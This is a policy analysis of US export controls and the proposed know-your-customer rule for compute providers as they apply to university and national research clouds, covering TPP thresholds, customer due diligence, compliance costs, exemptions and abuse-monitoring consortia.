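TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of its numbers. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, that is:

**989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP**

It would take 759 H100s to exceed the threshold, since 12,000,000 divided by 15,824 is 758.3. The result is almost the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because the chip does about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. This avoids the problem in Biden's 2023 order, where the result could depend on which arithmetic a center used.

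The number of chips needed to reach the threshold varies by model. An older A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so it would take 2,404 of them. It would take about 300 chips with a 16-bit peak of about 2,500 trillion operations per second, like those announced for Argonne's new machines. A national cloud that replaces its old chips one for one could therefore pass the threshold without adding servers.

The table gives the aggregate TPP of some academic systems and training runs. The last column gives the share of each that institutions from the restricted countries could use before reaching 12,000,000 TPP.

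| Computing | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Share that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that trained BLOOM (France) | 384 A100s | 1.9 million | More than all of it |
| Large university cluster | 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | 76 percent |
| Main training runs for Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | 2,048 chips, each equal to an H100 | 32.4 million | 37 percent |
| All of Alps (Switzerland) | 10,752 chips, each equal to an H100 | 170 million | 7 percent |

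The threshold is high enough for most academic collaborations. A Chinese co-author who runs jobs on eight or even 80 chips is far below it, but a Chinese university that was a full partner in a project the size of Apertus 1.5 could well exceed it.

The threshold is still much lower than the 10^26 operations that might have triggered a report under the 2024 proposal. At 40 percent utilization, 759 H100s would need more than ten years to do that much computation. TPP also measures a rate rather than a total number of operations, so a customer who uses 800 H100s for an afternoon reaches the same TPP as one who uses them all year, though BIS may care more about the second customer.

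It is also unclear whether to count each customer's computing separately or add it together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies." Ten Chinese universities using 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold if it applies to their combined use, but not if it applies to each customer separately. Morrison Foerster's advice that operators consider separating these customers from others suggests that tracking the combined total is safer.

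On batch clusters, a user can often submit a job to the whole machine even if they normally get a small part of it. One account on Alps could in theory reach more than 14 times the threshold. This makes it unclear whether the threshold counts the chips a user could request or only those they actually get. BIS writes of a data center "providing" computing, which fits the second reading better. A center could easily remove the doubt by setting a limit in its scheduler, for example 700 H100s at any one time for all users from the restricted countries.

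### Computers in the United States

The control generally does not apply to data centers in the United States. BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers." The phrase "wherever located" is broader, but a license is needed only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. If Indiana University buys chips from a warehouse in California, the sale is none of these. If the university later gives a Chinese company time on the chips, that is not a transfer within a foreign country either.

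Jetstream2, Frontier and Empire AI are therefore outside this part of the rule, no matter how many Chinese institutions use them. Treasury sanctions can still bar some users, and older export rules still forbid Americans from knowingly supporting certain weapons programs and foreign military intelligence work.

An American university that runs a computer abroad needs to take export controls into account. Shipping controlled chips to a campus in Abu Dhabi is an export, even if the campus is legally part of a university in New York. If the computers on the two campuses worked as one system, the university would also have to consider whether to count them together.

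### Chinese universities and state institutes

BIS sometimes refers to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries and sometimes to an "entity" there. A university is not a company in ordinary English, so a Swiss center might hope that the rule excludes Tsinghua University.

Section 744.24 probably covers Chinese universities as well as companies. BIS uses the word "entity" when it describes the section, and "companies" mostly when it summarizes the rule or explains its purpose. For years it has put Chinese universities on its Entity List, the register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. The general definition of a person in the export regulations includes government agencies and nonprofit organizations. It would be odd for BIS to exclude universities from "entity" here, particularly since it says it is worried about military and intelligence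 uses. The same reasoning applies to state research institutes, such as those belonging to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

"Ultimate parent company" is harder to apply. Xiamen University, in China, has a branch campus in Malaysia. If that campus is a separate organization under Malaysian law, its headquarters are arguably in Malaysia and its parent is a university, not a company. BIS would probably still say that the rule covers the campus, because otherwise a Chinese university could avoid the rule by setting up a foreign subsidiary. But the campus could argue from the wording that it isn't covered, and a comment to BIS before 19 January could settle the question.

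A Chinese citizen who teaches at the University of São Paulo is not an entity headquartered in China, and neither is their employer. The case of a Tsinghua professor who joins a Swiss project is less clear, because BIS includes "indirect" access and computing supplied "for" an entity. If the professor is doing Tsinghua's research, the computing center should count their use as Tsinghua's.

### What a national AI cloud would need to ask

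A national AI cloud in Malaysia, Brazil or India would first have to work out whether it could exceed the threshold. A cloud with 500 H100s cannot, even if every user is Chinese. Its chip supplier may still ask questions, but the operator can answer them by stating the size of the machine.

A larger cloud would need to know something about each institution that applies for time. BIS expects data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in the restricted countries. In practice, an application form could ask:

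- where the institution is headquartered, and where its ultimate parent is;
- who owns or controls it;
- whether it will use the computing for another organization or pass it on;
- how many chips it will use at once.

The cloud provider needs to check where a customer or its parent company is headquartered, not which passports its users hold. Passports could even be misleading, since a Chinese doctoral student at a Brazilian university does not count toward the threshold, while a Malaysian employee of a Chinese company's local subsidiary does. A public university's headquarters are easy to confirm. Start-ups need more work, because a company registered in Kuala Lumpur may belong to a Cayman Islands holding company owned by someone in Shenzhen. A minority investor from China would not by itself give an Indian start-up a Chinese parent, but the provider would have to find out how large the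 stake is and whether it brings control.

Who runs the machines matters in India, where the government subsidizes time on GPUs that belong to private data center companies. If a Chinese-owned start-up got a very large share of one company's chips, the owner or operator would need the license, not the ministry that paid for the time. The ministry may know more about the start-up because it reviews the start-up's application, so it would have to share what it learned.

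Sending advanced chips to Malaysia or Brazil now also requires a license, whoever the users are. The same applies to Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, because Commerce thinks there is a high risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to someone else. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Malaysian government cloud that buys its own chips would not qualify for this exemption. One that rents from an American company's data center in Malaysia might avoid the destination license, but the limit on customers would still apply.

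India is not one of the five countries, though Commerce can add others. An Indian cloud provider mainly has to monitor its customers, while a Malaysian one also needs approval for its chips. BIS could attach conditions to that approval, which might include customer checks, judging by the January rule on exports to China. The same November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that BIS published in January 2025 and never enforced.

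### Linked academic sites

The rule adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers," so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading that customer's computing across several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Research computing centers are almost always connected to one another, since most countries have a fast network for their universities. That alone should not link them under this description, because two universities that exchange files but run separate job queues are not balancing workloads. Two centers that each schedule their own jobs also should not count as linked just because one body awards time on both machines.

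By contrast, four sites that a national cloud treats as one pool fit the description well if researchers submit jobs without choosing a site and the software copies the data to wherever chips are free. With 250 H100s each, the four sites would have 15.8 million TPP together, although none could exceed the threshold alone.

Particle physicists have shared computing across borders for decades. The computing grid for CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, copies data among centers in dozens of countries and sends jobs to whichever centers have room. Physicists at Chinese institutes use it too. Most of its work runs on ordinary processors, which the control does not cover, so the grid is probably well below the threshold. Members of a similar grid built from AI chips would have to decide who keeps a running total of each customer's computing use, because no single center would have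 a record of all of a customer's jobs.

### What each rule leaves uncovered

The export control and the 2024 proposal both concern rented computing, but they overlap less than that suggests. The table compares them on some typical cases, assuming Commerce adopted the proposal as written.

| Case | 2024 proposal | Export control in force |
|---|---|---|
| A person in Romania rents one small server from an American cloud company | Provider verifies identity | Not covered |
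| The University of São Paulo holds an allocation on an American research cloud | Provider verifies identity | Not covered |
| A Chinese company uses 5,000 H100s in Ohio | Provider verifies identity and might have to report training | Not covered |
| A Chinese company uses 5,000 H100s at a Malaysian-owned data center | Not covered, unless the center resells an American service | License needed |
| A Chinese university uses 2,000 of the chips in Alps | Not covered | License probably needed |
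| A Chinese university uses 100 of the chips in Alps | Not covered | Not covered, unless other restricted users bring the total over the threshold |

The proposal would cover far more people than the export control, because its identity checks apply no matter how little computing a customer rents. The export control would not stop a hacker who rents one cheap server for a week.

The export control covers foreign-owned data centers and the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, both of which the proposal leaves out. It applies to running a finished model as well as training one, so a Chinese company could need a license to rent enough chips to operate a large chatbot. It also classifies a local subsidiary by its parent company's country. The proposal would treat a Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company as a U.S. person and exempt its account if no individual abroad were a beneficial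 owner. The export control treats the same subsidiary as Chinese when it rents chips in Brazil.

The Ohio case is the most important gap today because the 2024 proposal is not in force. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia without a license can still try to rent them in the United States, where no general rule requires the provider to verify its customer's identity. A public research cloud is unlikely to give the company that many chips, but a commercial provider might.

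### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered controlling such access more directly. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control law to let Commerce regulate a foreign person's remote use of controlled items, such as AI chips, over the internet or through a cloud service. Commerce would no longer have to tie the restriction to a shipment of chips, so it could apparently require a license for remote use of a computer in the United States, including one at a university.

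The Act would impose a license requirement only through regulations written by Commerce, and Commerce could exempt academic computing or set a threshold as high as the one in section 744.24. The Act would also strengthen the legal basis for the November rule if a data center operator challenged BIS's power to require a license for a change in who uses chips the operator already owns.

The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed a new version in January 2026. No Senate vote on it was known as of early December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

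## Arguments for and against covering public providers

The case for covering public computing providers is strong for the few machines that could train a very large AI model and fairly weak for an ordinary campus cluster. Research clouds that offer virtual machines fall in between, because a hacker could use one much like a commercial server. Nearly all the published debate concerns commercial clouds, so applying it to universities takes some extrapolation. No comment on the 2024 proposal from a university or research computing organization has been found, though the 522 submissions may well include one.

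A supporter of coverage could argue as follows:

1. The danger comes from the computing, so it does not matter who owns the computer.
2. If only commercial clouds check identities, people with something to hide will move to providers that don't.
3. Public providers can afford the checks.
4. Identifying customers deters attackers, or at least helps investigators find them.

If identity checks don't work, Commerce has no good reason to impose them on Amazon either. If they work but universities pose little risk, Commerce could adopt the rule but exempt universities.

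### Whether it matters who owns the computer

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim recommend that the US government require compute providers to identify customers who use enough computing power to train one of the most capable models. They define a compute provider as an entity that gives access to computing power, and suggest that the scheme might also cover companies that train models on their own machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues prefer "compute provider" to "cloud" because "cloud" describes a business model and they care about the supply of computing power. They argue that compute providers could check identities and keep records, as governments already require banks and airlines to do.

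The reasoning in both papers extends to universities, though neither proposes anything specifically for them. A model trained on Solstice, the 100,000-chip machine planned at Argonne, would be as capable as the same model trained in a commercial data center. If the government is worried about capability, it should want to know about both training runs.

The same two papers give a good reason to leave most universities out. Egan and Heim would set the threshold at roughly the computing used to train OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, so that the costs fall only on operators able to absorb them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that this training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the interim threshold in Biden's order. A university cluster with 1,000 H100s would need about 19 months to do that much computing, even if it ran nothing else. Heim and colleagues likewise target providers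 that can support large-scale AI and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

Heim and colleagues' scheme is therefore much narrower than the 2024 proposal, which would require identity checks on foreign customers however little computing they use. But it is wider in that providers would also have to record and check domestic customers above the threshold, and an AI company could not avoid the rules by describing its training as internal use. By that logic, a university would have to keep records even if its own American professors trained a model of that size on its own cluster.

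The amount of computing a customer uses is a poor guide to the risk of hacking, the other concern behind the proposal. A server that costs a few dollars a day is enough to send fraudulent emails or control a network of infected computers. Egan and Heim suggested a light identity check for every cloud customer and a thorough one for anybody above the threshold. Under that scheme, Jetstream2 would need at least the light check, since users can host public websites there. An ordinary batch cluster is less useful to a hacker, because jobs stop after a fixed time and usually run on machines that aren't directly reachable from the internet.

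Universities can argue that the risk depends on the user as well as the machine. Most of their users work or study at a known institution, and reviewers read the larger applications before anyone gets computing time. This peer review protects well against invented projects but poorly against dishonest collaborators, because reviewers judge the science rather than the applicant's identity, and a lead researcher can later add a colleague unknown to the reviewers.

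A university's AI work may be dangerous even if it is small. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models that need little computing already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and BSA concedes that a computing threshold would miss powerful smaller models. Egan and Heim still oppose monitoring all AI training, because it would produce too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry. They would leave the smaller models to other safeguards.

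### Whether users would move to public machines

Supporters and critics agree that some customers would leave American clouds if only American clouds had to identify them. Egan and Heim worry that a purely American scheme would push customers who value privacy toward countries with lighter rules, and Heim and colleagues think their own scheme can succeed only if other countries adopt it too. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, expects some foreign customers to switch to foreign providers or to less secure machines of their own. None of them discusses customers moving to universities.

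A public machine would be an awkward substitute for someone who wants to avoid an identity check at Amazon. They could open an account with a foreign cloud company in minutes, but to use ACCESS they would need their own research project or a lead researcher willing to add them to one. To use thousands of chips for weeks, they would also have to work closely with the computing center's staff.

The best evidence that restricted users look for ways around American rules comes from commercial clouds. In August 2024, Reuters reported that at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services, according to public tender documents. One of them, Shenzhen University, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and H100 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 9,000 chip-hours,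 roughly a ten-thousandth of the computing needed for 10^26 operations. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal described a larger effort, in which Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and used about 300 rented servers there.

These cases show that users go elsewhere when they are restricted from buying chips, but an identity check lets nearly everyone in, so it would give an ordinary Chinese university much less reason to leave. It would mostly drive away people who need to hide their identity, and they are unlikely to publish tenders. The 2024 proposal might still have produced a record of Shenzhen University's purchase. The Chinese intermediary would probably have counted as a foreign reseller, so Amazon would have had to make sure the intermediary verified its customers.

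There is no known case of a restricted user training a model on an American public research computer under a false identity. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because universities have had no general duty to look for such users. Reuters found its cases through documents that Chinese institutions publish about what they plan to buy, and a free allocation of computing time doesn't produce such documents.

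In the best-known abuse of academic supercomputers, in May 2020, hackers broke into research machines in several European countries, in some cases to mine cryptocurrency. The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centers, reported that the attackers moved between centers using stolen login details. The accounts belonged to real researchers, so checking identities when the accounts were opened would not have kept the hackers out.

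The displacement argument is stronger for large public machines than for small ones. A hacker shut out of campus clusters has many alternatives, including, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition points out, a cheap used computer on an open wireless network. Someone who wants to train a very large model has few machines to choose from, so each one without checks matters more. The November 2026 export control has made the foreign machines harder for Chinese organizations to use.

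Egan and Heim want providers to compare customer records to catch projects split among several of them, but they note that antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. They suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. Public providers have an easier solution for part of the problem, because ACCESS awards credits for many machines and can add up the credits one project uses across them. That total would leave out any computing the same people do on a campus cluster or a commercial cloud.

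### What the checks would cost a campus center

The Department of Commerce (2024) gives an average of 274 hours for a provider's first year, which is the midpoint of two cases in its cost tables. A provider with 100 new foreign accounts a year would need 125 hours, and one with 1,000 would need 422.

A small campus center would probably have fewer than 100. The table below applies Commerce's lower estimates to a center with ten new foreign customers a year. The last row assumes that Commerce adopted the broad reading, which also covers foreign users whom lead researchers add to their projects, and that the center had to verify 300 people in total.

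| Task | How often | Staff time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the rule | Once | 12 hours | $1,806 |
| Write the program | Once | 80 hours | $9,440 |
| Update the program | Every year | 36 hours | $4,872 |
| Certify it to Commerce | Every year | 13 hours | $1,729 |
| Verify 10 foreign customers | Every year | 3 hours | $390 |
| Verify 300 foreign people instead | Every year | 100 hours | $11,700 |

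The center would spend about $11,200 at the start and then about $7,000 a year, or $18,300 a year under the broad reading. These sums are small compared with hardware prices, since one server with eight H100s can cost more than $200,000.

The estimates leave out the time the center would spend confirming that its other account holders are U.S. persons, because they count only accounts subject to the rule. Commerce's higher estimate assumes three program updates a year, costing $39,624 in total. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects a report on an AI training run to take 20 minutes on average, which seems far too short given how much of the information the center would have to get from the researchers.

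Industry groups think compliance would cost many times more than Commerce estimates. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, compared with Commerce's estimate of $39. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. SIIA calculated that American banks spend about 5.2 percent of their revenue on know-your-customer compliance. It applied that share to the American cloud industry and got $2.5 billion a year, nearly 15 times Commerce's highest estimate for all providers.

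For a campus center with a yearly budget of $1 million, 5.2 percent would be $52,000. That is probably too high, because banks also have to monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The $1 million estimate would suit a company that has to rebuild an automatic sign-up system for customers worldwide. A campus center has far fewer new customers and already knows many of them. It would likely spend more than Commerce expects, especially on legal advice, but far less than $1 million.

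The nearest thing to a university view comes from comments on another Commerce rule, the 2025 Affiliates Rule. That rule extended export restrictions on certain listed foreign organizations to companies they own, so universities had to investigate who owned their foreign partners. COGR, an association of research universities, and two other university groups objected (COGR 2025). They expected the rule to burden smaller and teaching-focused institutions most, because these have few compliance staff. They also expected universities to duplicate one another's work, because BIS offered no central database of its ownership decisions. The groups wrote a month after the rule took effect, so their claims about the burden were predictions. Commerce suspended the rule for a year in November 2025.

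The 2024 proposal most resembles the Affiliates Rule when an American center's customer is a foreign institution, because the center would also have to find out who controls that institution. The Affiliates Rule was harsher in other ways. COGR feared it would penalize universities that made good-faith mistakes about a partner's ownership, while the proposal requires only a reasonable belief about the customer's identity.

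The greater difficulty for public providers is that they cannot pass the cost on. A commercial provider can raise its prices or cut its free services. CCIA, a trade association for communications and technology companies, warns that cloud companies would withdraw many of the free security services that small businesses and charities use. Nearly everything a public provider offers is free, so the money would come out of its research budget. The universities made a similar point about the Affiliates Rule, which came as federal agencies were proposing to cut the overhead payments that help fund compliance offices.

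A small center might find it easier to turn outsiders away than to comply. If a university counted as a cloud provider only because its cluster had 40 guests, the yearly update and certification alone would cost about $165 per guest. The university could avoid the rule by refusing guests, who would then lose access even though nobody had found that they posed a risk.

### Whether identity checks work

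Critics rely mainly on a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body. The committee said the identity checks in Trump's 2021 order would be unlikely to reduce foreign attackers' abuse of American servers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, CCIA and Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, all rely on this report.

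Attackers can get around an identity check by paying with prepaid cards and using temporary telephone numbers, or by stealing the login details of a real American, whose account the proposal would exempt. Some never rent a server. CCIA gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that hid its attacks behind other people's routers and security cameras. The committee also warned that identity checks could make things worse, because criminals would sell more stolen identities to meet the new demand.

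This evidence is serious but not conclusive. The committee's members are executives from telecommunications and technology companies, some of which would have to pay for the checks. The committee also acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on a rigorous study of policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. The lack of studies means only that nobody has shown whether the checks work, though the Internet Infrastructure Coalition treats it as a reason to drop the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security admits that it lacks the data to put a value on the rule's benefits. That gap hurts Commerce's case more than the critics' because Commerce is proposing to impose the costs.

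The rule the committee judged was also slightly different, because it still included national identification numbers. Dropping them made the checks cheaper but probably easier to fool.

Supporters can argue that the checks would be useful even if they didn't stop every attacker, since one of Commerce's stated aims is to help law enforcement obtain records after an attack. Even a false identity comes with a means of payment, a telephone number and internet addresses, and a careless attacker may reuse one of them. SIIA replies that false identities would mislead investigators and make attackers harder to find. Either outcome is plausible, depending on the attacker's skill. A free allocation would give investigators less evidence than a commercial account, since there may be no payment to trace.

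Banking offers some evidence about what makes these duties effective. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion, with customers splitting large sums into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold until Congress made that a crime. Voci objects to the comparison with banking because banks around the world follow common standards for verifying identity, and cloud companies have none. Egan and Heim accept that such standards matter and want the United States to help create an international body for computing, but building one would take years.

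Identity checks look more useful for regulating large AI training runs than for preventing hacking. Nobody can rent thousands of chips for months with a stolen credit card, and Egan and Heim note that orders of this size usually involve negotiations with a sales team. They expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it, so a provider would have few borderline cases to investigate. They suggest issuing warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cutting off anyone who reaches the threshold without passing the checks.

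Some critics accept such a duty if Commerce makes it narrow enough. BSA says know-your-customer rules can play an important role if they target the most capable models. It proposes that foreign customers report their own computing use to the government and that providers only check that they have done so. Voci asks Commerce to exclude fine-tuning and to require reports only when a foreign customer does about 10^26 operations on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. Solstice is one of very few public machines now running or announced that could reach that threshold.

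Staff at a public computing provider would normally know who was behind a very large AI training run, so another identity check would add little. A report on the run could still be useful to the Commerce Department, though the Department of Energy owns the national laboratories' computers and could report such runs to Commerce directly.

A small campus center may do better to spend its money on login security than on compliance. CCIA argues that companies would have to divert resources from more effective protection, and the 2020 attacks on European supercomputers suggest that this applies to research centers too. In the cheapest case, compliance would take 52 hours a year, which is more than a week's work for one person, and a small center may have only one person who works on security.

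### Effects on privacy and international research

Keeping identity records also creates risks. BSA points out that storing customers' details makes a provider a more attractive target for thieves, and it wants Commerce to cut the retention period from two years to at most 90 days. That would give investigators much less time to use the records, and they may not learn of an attack until months after it happened. CCIA fears that other governments would copy the rule and use it to identify dissidents and journalists. A scientist living under such a government might also hesitate to let an American university keep their home address and a log of every visit.

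Universities might respond to the rule by avoiding some foreign colleagues. COGR predicted that under the Affiliates Rule, universities would turn down useful collaborations because they could not establish who owned the partner. Under the 2024 proposal, a computing center facing a possible $250,000 penalty could likewise turn away a researcher whose documents were hard to check.

Some warning signs that advocates propose would also fit ordinary academic work. Egan and Heim suggest that providers consider whether a customer connects from a country of concern, exchanges large amounts of data with it, or has senior managers affiliated with research institutions there. A climate project that shares its simulations with the Chinese Academy of Sciences could match all three. Egan and Heim would apply these signs only to customers above their computing threshold, which few academic projects would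 reach. If Commerce used them for every foreign customer, a university would have to investigate many harmless collaborations.

Voci would limit the identity checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempt those from American allies and trade partners. A university would still have to check colleagues in China, one of the countries whose scientists publish most often with Americans. The exemption could also save less work on colleagues in Germany or Canada than it appears to, because an attacker in a country of concern could claim to be in Canada, and the university could not rule that out without checking the identity of customers who really are there.

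## How an exemption would work

Under the 2024 proposal, a university could ask the Commerce Department to exempt it from most of the customer identification rules, but it might not get the exemption and could easily lose it. Even with an exemption, the university would have to report large AI training runs by foreign users. Commerce would serve public computing providers better by exempting research accounts as a category, which Trump's 2021 order already allows.

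### What an exemption would lift

Under section 7.306, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider whose security practices already deter abuse of its computers. The text, which AGORA reproduces in full, is inconsistent about which duties the provider would be exempt from.

| Passage | What an exempt provider could ignore |
|---|---|
| Paragraph (a) | Everything except training reports (7.308) and enforcement (7.309) |
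| Paragraph (b) | The identification program (7.302) and its certification (7.304) |
| Paragraph (e) | The same two sections, plus compliance assessments (7.305) |
| Preamble | Sections 7.302 through 7.305, which include the rules on foreign resellers (7.303) |

Paragraph (a) probably sets the outer limit of what the Secretary may grant, while (b) and (e) describe the effect of a particular finding. Paragraphs (b) and (e) still conflict over section 7.305, which requires every provider to keep a written identification program and give Commerce a copy on request. Paragraph (e) makes more sense, because under (b) a university exempted from having a program would still be required to keep one. Both paragraphs would lift the foreign-reseller rules only for resellers that Commerce had examined individually.

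Paragraph (a) would also exempt providers from special measures, such as a ban on accounts from a particular country. But Order 13984 allows exemptions only from rules issued under its first section, and the special measures come from its second. Commerce could also revoke an exemption to impose a special measure. An exempt university could therefore still lose its users in a country that Commerce restricted.

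No version of the exemption lifts the duty to report training runs or the penalties for failing to report them. Biden's 2023 order allowed exemptions from the checks on foreign resellers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security cites no similar power to grant exemptions from the training reports, which may be why it left them in place. Trump has since revoked the 2023 order. If Commerce based the reports on section 1 of the 2021 order instead, it could exempt universities from them too.

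The reporting duty makes an exemption less valuable for a large machine. A report must include identifying details that an exempt center might never have collected, and the center would first have to know that the customer was foreign. The reporting duty hardly matters for a smaller research cloud such as Jetstream2, which opened with 360 A100 chips. Those chips would need about 28 years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, the interim threshold in Biden's order.

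### The abuse deterrence program

To qualify, a provider would need an abuse deterrence program, a security program that watches for malicious cyber activity on its accounts. The identification program is mostly about who opens an account, and the deterrence program is mostly about what happens on it afterward. The provider would have to:

1. identify its red flags, meaning patterns or activities that suggest possible malicious cyber activity;
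2. detect them, by sharing and analyzing data with other providers where feasible;
3. respond to them;
4. update the program as attackers' methods and its own services change;
5. put a senior person or body in charge, train staff and oversee resellers.

The provider would choose red flags based on its past incidents, known weaknesses in its systems and warnings from outside. Its response to a flag could range from watching the account or contacting the customer to closing the account and notifying law enforcement. It could also decide that a flag needed no response. The program would have to suit the provider's size and complexity, so a campus center would not need a program as elaborate as Amazon's.

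In its comments, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition says a deterrence program would probably burden providers more than the identification program it replaces. It also points out that one suggested kind of red flag is suspicious identity information, which a provider can notice only if it collects identity information.

The second objection is weaker for a university, which already holds most of that information about its own people. The first is stronger, because Commerce estimates that a small center would spend only a few hours a year verifying new foreign customers, and the center would struggle to run a monitoring program in so little time. An exemption would mainly attract centers that already monitor their systems for other reasons and would only have to document what they do.

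### The request and the decision

The provider would send Commerce a written description of its program. Commerce could ask for more information. Before deciding, it would have to consult the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. It would then weigh five factors:

- whether the program's size and complexity suit the provider's services;
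- whether the provider's ability to deter, detect and respond to red flags is "sufficiently robust";
- whether its oversight of resellers is effective;
- how far it cooperates with law enforcement, within the law;
- whether it takes part in a consortium of providers.

A university's nonprofit status, review of research proposals and free computing would count toward an exemption only where they help it stop abuse. The university might do well on reseller oversight, since most computing centers have no resellers.

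Once exempt, the university would have to keep its program up to date, tell Commerce about significant changes and file a notice every year. Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

Commenters complained more about this procedure than about the idea of an exemption. CCIA objects that Commerce set no deadline for its decision and offers no notice before revoking an exemption, no appeal, and no grace period if it refuses one. The coalition wants examples of acceptable red flags and some guidance on which services need a more complex program. The text clearly has these gaps, though Commerce has been somewhat more precise elsewhere. Its January 2026 rule on chip exports to China limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold to American customers, although it too leaves "rigorous" customer checks undefined.

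A university that lost its exemption would break the rule immediately, because it would have no identification program. By Commerce's estimates, it would need 92 hours to learn the rule and write a program, before verifying any customers. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research group, asks Commerce to give providers a reasonable chance to fix problems before it revokes an exemption. The institute also wants Commerce to publish the minimum elements of an acceptable program, and to start the one-year compliance period only after a good-faith application has failed.

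The institute would go further and make the deterrence program the normal way to comply, with identification as the alternative. That would suit a cloud company with a large security team, but it could hurt a small campus center, where checking a few identities would probably cost less than running a deterrence program.

### A deterrence program for a research cloud

Jetstream2 is a good test case because its users control whole virtual computers and can connect them to the public internet. Indiana University, which runs it, could define red flags for several stages of an account.

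When someone applies, a flag might be a personal email address where an institutional one would be normal, or a professor whose supposed department doesn't list them. After the account opens, it might be logins from two continents within an hour, a new machine that tries thousands of passwords on outside servers, or a processor running at full capacity on an account requested for a small website. A complaint from a victim would also count, as would a message from another university that someone had stolen a researcher's password.

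Commercial providers look for similar mismatches. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) describes how they compare a new customer's internet address, location, email domain and payment details, and ask for more proof if these are inconsistent. Some have the customer turn off a virtual private network or hold an identity document up to a camera. Jetstream2 has no payment details to compare, but it has the project's application and could ask each user to sign in through their home university, which would confirm that the person still works or studies there.

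Indiana could detect much of this from outside a virtual machine, using login records, network traffic and processor use. It would have trouble seeing what happened inside, since the user controls the operating system and can encrypt the data. An attacker who uses a machine only to relay a little traffic might never be noticed. One member of Kelly and Saade's working group said attackers' workloads are often very light and spread over several clouds.

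Academic work would also cause false alarms. Computer scientists scan the internet to measure it, and a project may be inactive for eight months and then resume before a conference deadline. A login from Brazil might be suspicious on a small company's account but ordinary on a climate project with Brazilian members. Staff could compare the activity with the research described in the application, which a commercial provider usually can't do.

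Approval would have to come from the university's board, a committee of the board, or a member of senior management. At Indiana that could be the vice president for information technology. The manager of Jetstream2 is probably too junior. Indiana would also need an agreement with ACCESS, the national program that awards the computing time, because some of the flags would appear in applications that ACCESS handles.

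CloudBank, which arranges commercial cloud accounts for researchers, would find the program harder to run. Kelly and Saade note that resellers typically see who their customers are but not what those customers do. They expect a reseller that wants an exemption to have its supplier do the monitoring, so CloudBank would depend on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for that work.

### What a consortium of universities could share

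Commerce would look more favorably on a provider that joins a consortium to analyze data about attacks without exposing customers' personal details. Membership would be optional. The consortium would have to offer tools and expertise to smaller providers, which might be the main reason for a campus center to join.

Kelly and Saade, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, describe how such a body could start. Most of their working group came from cloud companies, and Microsoft paid for part of the project, so their preference for a consortium over identity checks is unsurprising. Their practical advice is still useful. They would begin with an informal group that exchanges policies and warnings, then test shared software and choose a host organization, and only later connect the members' detection systems.

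Universities could manage the informal stage cheaply because they already exchange security warnings through the Research and Education Networks Information Sharing and Analysis Center at Indiana University. Members could share attackers' internet addresses, descriptions of how attacks unfolded, stolen login names, and a model deterrence program for each to adapt. In the 2020 attacks on European supercomputers, a quick warning from the first victim could have protected the others.

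For the last stage, Kelly and Saade recommend federated learning, a way for members to train a shared AI model without pooling their data. A central server sends every member the same model for spotting abuse. Each member trains it on its own customer records and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers, so no member sees another's records. The server combines the changes and sends out an improved version, and the cycle repeats.

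This would be difficult for universities. The members would first have to agree on a common format for their records, and a batch cluster's job log is very different from a record of virtual machines. Most centers have few confirmed cases of abuse to learn from. An attacker who got into one member's system could feed the shared model false examples and teach it to ignore real attacks. Adding random noise to the changes protects privacy but can make the model less accurate. A mailing list and a good contact at each center would probably help most campuses more, at least at first.

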